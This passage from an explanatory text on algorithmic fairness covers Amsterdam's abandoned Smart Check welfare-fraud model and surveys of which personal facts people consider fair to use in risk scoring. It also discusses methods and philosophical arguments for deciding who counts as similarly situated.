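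| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at identifying cases that deserved investigation. Lighthouse thought the 0.56 threshold was too low, which is plausible because half the cases in the training records were problems. The city could have corrected that by raising the threshold. The reversed bias was harder to explain. The model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so officials could not compare the two on the same applicants.

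The city's own account is more favorable. Its research website, Openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the final evaluation found the model apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the test for bias inconclusive. On the number of flags, Lighthouse is more convincing because it worked from the pilot's error counts, though officials could not fully reproduce some of their earlier results when they reran the tests. The two accounts may be partly compatible if the city meant the proportion of false positives, which it had set out to reduce. For example, if caseworkers flagged 100 people for investigation, 55 of them wrongly, and the model flagged 150, 80 of them wrongly, the proportion would fall from 55 to 53 percent, but 25 more people would be investigated needlessly.

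The evidence of bias may be better described as inconclusive. If the model flagged 160 of the 1,600 applicants, half of them wrongly, and equal numbers of men and women had applied, a 22 percent gap would mean that 44 women and 36 men were wrongly flagged. A difference that small could easily arise by chance. It would be weak evidence that the model was biased against women, but it would not assure the city that the model was fair.

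### The people whom the model scored

City staff had presented the plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. It said that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and it objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without openness or democratic control. It also thought that processing so much personal information was disproportionate, since only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. That figure leaves out honest mistakes, which the city also wanted to catch, but the council's point still holds for the many applicants who had neither committed fraud nor made a mistake.

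The city removed age and some other variables, as advised, but went ahead with the model despite advice against it. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said they had distrusted the plan from the start. Asked about the bias among caseworkers, she replied that the council had always said the existing system was discriminatory too, so her objection to the model was consistent and did not depend on defending the caseworkers.

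Some evidence suggests that better safeguards would not have won people like her over. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, which summarizes a study of benefit recipients' views and uses Smart Check as its example, reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change the basic opposition of the people affected. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in designing such systems, but Amsterdam did involve them, and they told the city not to build one.

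Elected politicians had even less say. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to start. She later said officials had followed many protocols without settling what kinds of profiling the city considered justified, a question she considered political.

Outside experts were divided. Hans de Zwart, a former head of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who advised the city, argued that balancing errors between two large groups can hide unfairness to smaller ones. Suppose 50 migrant men, 50 migrant women, 50 Dutch men and 50 Dutch women have their papers in order, and the model wrongly flags 5, 15, 15 and 5 of them, respectively. The error rate is 20 percent for migrants, Dutch people, men and women, but migrant women are three times as likely as Dutch women to be investigated. Checking combinations of gender and background would reveal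 this gap, but de Zwart added that others might remain in ever narrower groups, such as migrant women in certain postal codes. He also doubted that anyone should use records of past behavior to judge what citizens will do.

Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, asked why people hold a model to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, correctly pointed out that de Zwart's argument about hidden combinations also applies to caseworkers. This weakens de Zwart's case against the model when it is compared with caseworkers. It does less to answer his other argument, that the model might not be useful enough to justify the risk, and that argument was easier to make after the pilot.

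### The end of the project and later Dutch decisions

In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended that the city stop. De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The council agreed with his decision in April 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

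No method of selecting people for investigation can be guaranteed free of bias. In Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 draft letter *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink conceded that the city cannot prevent bias among its staff because every person has biases. The letter announced a new pilot in which investigators would check some people at random as well as those under suspicion. The random checks would provide an estimate, missing from the training data, of how often people whom nobody suspects make mistakes. If these checks found errors equally often among men and women, but caseworkers kept sending more women to investigators, the city would have good evidence that sex was influencing caseworkers' suspicions.

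The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, not long after the project ended. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) cites an evaluation that found the Participation Council was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. The rules for its successor exclude former members of the old council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). An amendment that October, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025), reserves at least six of up to twelve seats for benefit recipients or organizations that represent them.

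Experts are drafting a national technical agreement on how to test profiling algorithms for discrimination. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, says that lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure where statistical tests overlap with the legal test for discrimination and where they differ, so Amsterdam's choice among the four measures would be no easier today. Even a well-tested model depends on up-to-date records. Bits of Freedom (2025) gives the example of an applicant whose assets were once too high to qualify for benefits but no longer are. An algorithm could misjudge this applicant if the municipality has not recorded the change.

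De Zwart had asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but do not apply. Since 2022, the national benefits agency has used an algorithm for a similarly helpful purpose, finding parents who may have to repay large amounts of childcare benefit so that it can offer them a personal adviser. By June 2024, more than 1,800 parents had accepted. But Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported on December 5 that the agency still had not registered the algorithm, despite serious flaws that the national audit office had identified in May 2025. The auditors worried that colleagues who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes. A parent has little to fear from a high score that leads only to an offer of help, unless the agency can use what she tells her adviser against her.

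## Surveys of which personal facts people think fair to use

Amsterdam consulted an advisory council of up to 15 people about its fraud model. Researchers have surveyed much larger groups, mostly Americans, on similar questions. They typically ask respondents to rate how fair it is to use particular facts in a given decision, such as whether to grant bail. The answers show which sets of facts people would accept as predictors, and some surveys also test why people disagree.

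### The facts behind COMPAS

*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2017 survey of 576 Americans about COMPAS, the risk score that Eric Loomis challenged in Wisconsin. A panel that roughly matched the US population supplied 380 of the respondents, and the other 196 were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The respondents read that judges in Broward County, Florida, were using a computer program to help decide whom to release on bail. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of fact from the COMPAS questionnaire. The table shows the Mechanical Turk workers' answers, leaving out neutral ones.

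| Fact about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Neighborhood safety | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
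| Education and behavior at school | 21% | 71% |

Nearly everyone accepted the use of past and present crimes, the facts that John Monahan would allow in sentencing scores. Most respondents rejected half of the ten facts, although none of the ten is a trait that discrimination law protects. The panel respondents ranked the facts in a similar order but agreed less with one another.

To find out why, the researchers asked respondents to rate each fact on eight properties that might make it seem fair or unfair. They then estimated how much each property mattered when the others stayed the same. The table shows how the odds of a respondent calling a fact fair changed with each extra point on the seven-point scale.

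| Property of the fact | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| It is relevant to the decision | 2.47 |
| It can cause the outcome (here, breaching bail) | 1.29 |
| Officials can assess it reliably | 1.27 |
| A person can change it by choice | 1.18 |
| It is private | 0.95 |
| Using it can cause a vicious cycle | 0.84 |
| Using it can harm legally protected groups | No clear effect |
| Belonging to a protected group can cause it | No clear effect |

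A respondent with a 50 percent chance of calling a fact fair would have a 71 percent chance if she rated its relevance one point higher.

Using only a Mechanical Turk worker's ratings of a fact's properties, a formula predicted whether the worker would call the fact fair to use, and it was right 88 percent of the time. Always guessing "fair" would have been right 57 percent of the time. The same formula worked for most respondents even though they disagreed sharply about the properties, especially about cause and effect. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people judge fairness from a fact's properties in much the same way, and differ mainly over which properties the fact has. For example, two people may agree that defendants should not suffer for things outside their control, but disagree about whether defendants can control who their friends are.

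If that is right, better evidence could settle many of these disputes, but relevance, which had by far the largest effect, is not a purely factual property. Someone who thinks it wrong to hold a man's friends against him may call them irrelevant for that reason. The formula would then be predicting a moral judgment from a restatement of it.

Albach (2021), in *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, tested this partly by replacing relevance with a more factual property, whether the fact makes the decision more accurate. The 2,157 respondents each rated facts for one of six decisions, including bail, loans, hospital resources and child protection. The accuracy rating alone usually predicted their fairness judgments better than the other seven properties combined. In the original version with relevance, a formula trained on one kind of decision also predicted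 about 80 percent of the judgments on the others. These results make it less likely that the 2018 result was only a matter of wording, though people may persuade themselves that a fact they dislike is a poor predictor.

The 2018 survey did not cover race, sex or age, so it provides little evidence about discrimination. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 Americans how fair it was to use eight facts in the Broward County records. Race, sex and age received the lowest ratings. Conservatives thought it fairer than liberals did to use most of the facts, with a gap of about one point on the seven-point scale between the most conservative and most liberal respondents. Yet people of different politics ranked the facts in nearly the same order. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile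 records 0.7 to 0.8 points less fair than others did, but only about 48 respondents had attended one.

### Credit scores, speeding tickets and house numbers

Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, had a nationally representative sample of 1,095 American adults rate 16 facts that a car insurer might use to set prices and 16 that a lender might use to set interest rates. She told them that every fact helped to predict the outcome. If people disagreed only about whether the facts were predictive, this should have removed most of the disagreement.

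About three-quarters of respondents accepted an insurer's use of past accidents and a lender's use of rent payments, and about as many rejected an insurer's use of grocery purchases and a lender's use of race. Opinion was divided on much of the rest. For example, 36 percent called it fair for lenders to consider a person's recent addresses, and 37 percent called it unfair. Answers also depended on who was using the information. Using speeding tickets seemed fair to 75 percent for insurers but to 33 percent for lenders, while using credit scores seemed fair to 36 percent for insurers and 68 percent for lenders.

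Respondents rarely relied on the statistics when they explained their answers. Those who called a fact fair usually described a sensible link between it and the outcome, for example that someone who pays other bills on time will probably repay a loan. Those who called a fact unfair most often objected that it put morally different people in the same category. For example, one person may have moved house to escape debts and another to take a better job. About half accepted an insurer's use of a device that records hard braking and sharp turns, but only about 30 percent accepted one that records what time people drive. One respondent explained, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer."

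This is an objection to a set of predictors under which the shift worker and the drug dealer count as alike. An insurer could tell them apart by asking customers why they drive at night, but many would find that question more intrusive than the device.

*Discrimination and AI in Insurance* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues, 2025) reports a Dutch survey of 999 adults about ways of setting insurance premiums. On average, respondents thought only two of the facts they were asked about were fair to use, the car's top speed and how the customer drives, as measured by a tracker. They rejected the others, including house numbers. Some Dutch insurers have charged people more for car insurance if their house number contained a letter.

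Respondents who saw more logic in the insurers' practices thought them much fairer. Those who thought customers could influence the price also thought the practices fairer, though this link was weaker. These two properties resemble relevance and choice in the American survey, but they don't fully explain the judgments. Respondents thought that charging by the price of the car was logical and that buyers had some control over it, yet on average they still called it unfair. They also objected when an insurer charged more in neighborhoods with many burglaries and poorer people paid more as a result, even though the insurer had not intended this.

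Comparisons between countries are scarce. Of the 39 studies reviewed in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), 23 took place in the United States. For *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024), researchers asked people in several countries about tests of a system's results, such as equal error rates, but not about which facts the system may use. Profession may matter too. In *Legal Affiliates’ Views on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Kleanthous and Kasinidou repeated earlier research, this time with 150 people from legal backgrounds, whose views of fairness differed from those of previous samples.

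People therefore seem to share most of their principles, at least within the United States, and to disagree mainly about how particular facts fit them. Evidence cannot always settle those disagreements. For example, it can show how often people who move house miss loan payments, but not whether a lender may treat the unlucky movers like the unreliable ones. Nobody seems to have given respondents agreed evidence on all the properties and checked whether their judgments converged. Kiviat came closest, by telling everyone that the facts were predictive, and many of her respondents still disagreed. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably legitimate.

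### Learning a similarity measure from people's answers

A regulator could use such ratings to drop the facts that most people reject, but it would still need to decide how much each remaining fact should count. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 18 people designed their own tests for a credit-rating model. Some tests excluded certain facts, others limited how much a fact could matter, and most participants wanted more than one test. Dwork and colleagues' formula requires more exact information, a number for every pair of people.

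*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) proposes measuring how alike people are by asking a trusted judge, called a human fairness arbiter. The arbiter is a fair-minded person who knows the field, has no explicit biases and can recognize who is alike without having to define what makes them alike. The arbiter answers easy questions, such as whether Ana is more like Ben or more like Cai, and hard ones, such as how far apart Ana and Ben are on a scale from 0 to 1. Ilvento's method relies mostly on the easy questions because people struggle to give consistent numbers.

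1. Choose one person as a reference.
2. Use easy questions to sort everyone else by how much they resemble the reference.
3. Ask for a number at a few points along this order, and give the people in between approximate numbers.
4. For any two people, subtract their distances from the reference.

If one applicant is 0.2 from the reference and another is 0.5, the two are between 0.3 and 0.7 apart. The method uses the lower figure. Underestimating a distance is safe in one sense, because the formula then allows less difference in treatment than the judge would. But the method also treats two applicants who are both 0.5 from the reference as identical, however different they are. Ilvento therefore repeats the procedure with several references and keeps the largest distance found for each pair. A program then learns to estimate distances for people the judge has never seen.

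Other methods question many people. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019) asked which facts about a defendant a risk prediction may use, and had participants compare pairs of people. In *Elicited Adaptation* (2026), participants looked at pairs of defendants from the Broward County records and decided whether a risk score should treat the two similarly. A program then weighted age, sex, charge and criminal record to fit the answers as closely as possible. If participants often judged defendants of very different ages to be similar, the weight on age would shrink. In another task, participants decided whether the gap between two defendants' risk scores was acceptable. Such answers could help the scholarship committee decide how much a one-point difference in score should matter.

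By leaving race off the cards, the researchers had already made one choice about which features to compare. They also told participants that two defendants are "similarly situated" if giving them significantly different scores would be unfair. This definition is circular in the way Westen described, because people must already have a standard of fair treatment to say who is alike. The circularity is not a problem if the aim is to collect moral judgments, but the resulting measure of similarity cannot then justify those judgments.

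Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, tested a ready-made measure. They took 14 pairs of Maryland defendants with similar criminal records. In each pair, a model had labeled one defendant low risk and the other high risk. The 234 participants, all Americans with degrees, judged whether the different labels were fair. Some saw only the criminal records, while others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age group.

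| Facts shown | Judgments that the different labels were fair |
|---|---|
| Criminal record only | 54% |
| Record and race | 56% |
| Record and sex | 54% |
| Record and age group | 58% |

The differences between the rows are small enough to be due to chance. The first row matters more for anyone who hopes to automate judgments of similarity, because participants accepted different labels more often than not, even though the researchers had chosen the pairs as highly similar. The participants must have thought that small differences in the records mattered, or had a different idea of who is alike.

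Nguyen and colleagues concluded that a similarity measure should include age and sex but not race. Their experiment does not establish this, because none of the three had a clear effect on participants' answers. The conclusion rests largely on their legal and policy arguments. When they asked participants directly which facts a model should use, 92 percent chose criminal history, 36 percent age, 18 percent sex and 6 percent race.

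### Judges who conflict and judges who share a bias

Ilvento's main results assume a single judge, or judges who all agree. Suppose instead that two judges are asked whether Ben is more like Ana or Cai for the purposes of the scholarship. The first compares exam scores, on which Ana and Ben are tied, and answers Ana. The second compares margins over the school average, on which Ben and Cai are tied, and answers Cai. Each judge is consistent, and neither need be biased.

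If a program averaged the two judges' distances, Ana and Ben would be 0.5 apart, Ana and Cai 0.7, and Ben and Cai 0.2. Under this measure, the committee could give Ana a 73 percent chance of the scholarship, or Cai a 60 percent chance. The average matches neither judge's view of who is alike, and the committee would still have to choose whom to favor.

Fleisher warns that a measure could also inherit its judges' biases, which a larger panel may not correct. Suppose two defendants should be 0.2 apart, but a stereotype shared by all the judges adds 0.1 to their answers. Individual answers also vary at random, typically by about 0.2. If 100 judges answer, the random errors mostly cancel out, but the stereotype's effect remains, so the average will typically be within about 0.02 of 0.3 instead of the correct 0.2.

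One reply is to choose judges whose biases are likely to differ, which the surveys suggest means mixing people of different politics and including some with direct experience of the decision. That would help with biases that vary between such groups, but not with one that the whole society shares. Another reply is to show some of the judges the same pair with one defendant's race changed. If their answers differ from the other judges' answers, race is affecting them, though this test finds only the biases that somebody thinks to check.

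The best reply is that officials who decide without a measure have biases too, and outsiders can inspect a published measure more easily than an official's intuitions. This is a good reason to prefer a measure to unaided judgment, as long as people do inspect it. But it does not make the measure fair, and critics may disagree about what counts as a bias, such as whether a judge who gives great weight to juvenile records is prejudiced or sensible.

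### When reasonable people still disagree

The philosopher John Rawls explained in *Political Liberalism* (1993) why sincere and reasonable people reach different conclusions even after free discussion. He called the causes "burdens of judgment." The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter may weigh them differently, as the scholarship committee did with school averages. Concepts such as achievement have borderline cases. People's experiences shape how they judge, as attending a bail hearing may have done. Different kinds of considerations may also support each side, and no society can make room for every value.

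Rawls used the burdens of judgment mainly to explain disagreement about religion and philosophy. He concluded that reasonable people will not use state power to impose their whole outlook on others, and that they owe one another reasons that others could reasonably accept. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron argued that the same burdens make people disagree about justice itself. If so, a theory of justice is unlikely to end a dispute over which facts should count, and people will need a fair way to decide while they still disagree.

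The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed such a procedure, called accountability for reasonableness, in the late 1990s for American health insurers, which were refusing to pay for some expensive treatments. It has four conditions. For example, a lender that denies more applicants in one zone of a city would have to meet them as follows.

- **Public reasons:** it publishes the rule and the reason for it.
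- **Relevance:** the reason is one that fair-minded people, including applicants in that zone, could accept as bearing on loans.
- **Appeal:** applicants can challenge a decision, and the lender revises the rule if new evidence undermines it.
- **Enforcement:** a regulator or some other body makes sure that the lender meets the other three conditions.

A company that keeps its formula secret, as the seller of COMPAS does, fails the first condition.

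Critics can object that the relevance condition brings back the original dispute, since people disagree about whether the zone is relevant. The condition rules out some reasons, such as a preference for neighbors of one's own race, but it may leave several defensible rules. They can also object that a fair procedure can still produce a bad rule. Daniels and Sabin were mainly concerned with legitimacy, meaning whether people have good reason to accept a decision as binding even if they think it mistaken. Their conditions give the losing side an explanation and a way to reopen the case, which is more than most people scored by COMPAS received.

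If several rules pass, a majority vote is a reasonable way to choose among them. Waldron defended majority decision because it gives everyone's opinion equal weight, and the losers can try to win the next vote. But a vote cannot show that the winning rule is right. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues made this point about their own results, adding that lawmakers should not ban everything people dislike, since many people dislike paying taxes. A vote also gives little protection to people who are always outnumbered. Only 15 percent of respondents in the 2022 survey had attended a bail hearing, even though the researchers tried to recruit people with relevant experience.

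A majority can't always produce a similarity measure either. Suppose three judges compare three new applicants for the scholarship. One looks only at exam scores, another only at family income, and the third only at essay marks.

| Student | Exam score | Family income | Essay mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee | 80 | $50,000 | 5 |
| Eli | 81 | $20,000 | 7 |
| Fay | 83 | $30,000 | 4 |

The judges say, by two votes to one in each case, that Eli is more like Dee than like Fay, that Fay is more like Eli than like Dee, and that Dee is more like Fay than like Eli. These answers put Dee and Eli closer together than Eli and Fay, Eli and Fay closer than Fay and Dee, and Fay and Dee closer than Dee and Eli. Each judge's own answers are consistent, but no set of distances can satisfy all three majorities, so whoever builds the measure has to overrule one of them.
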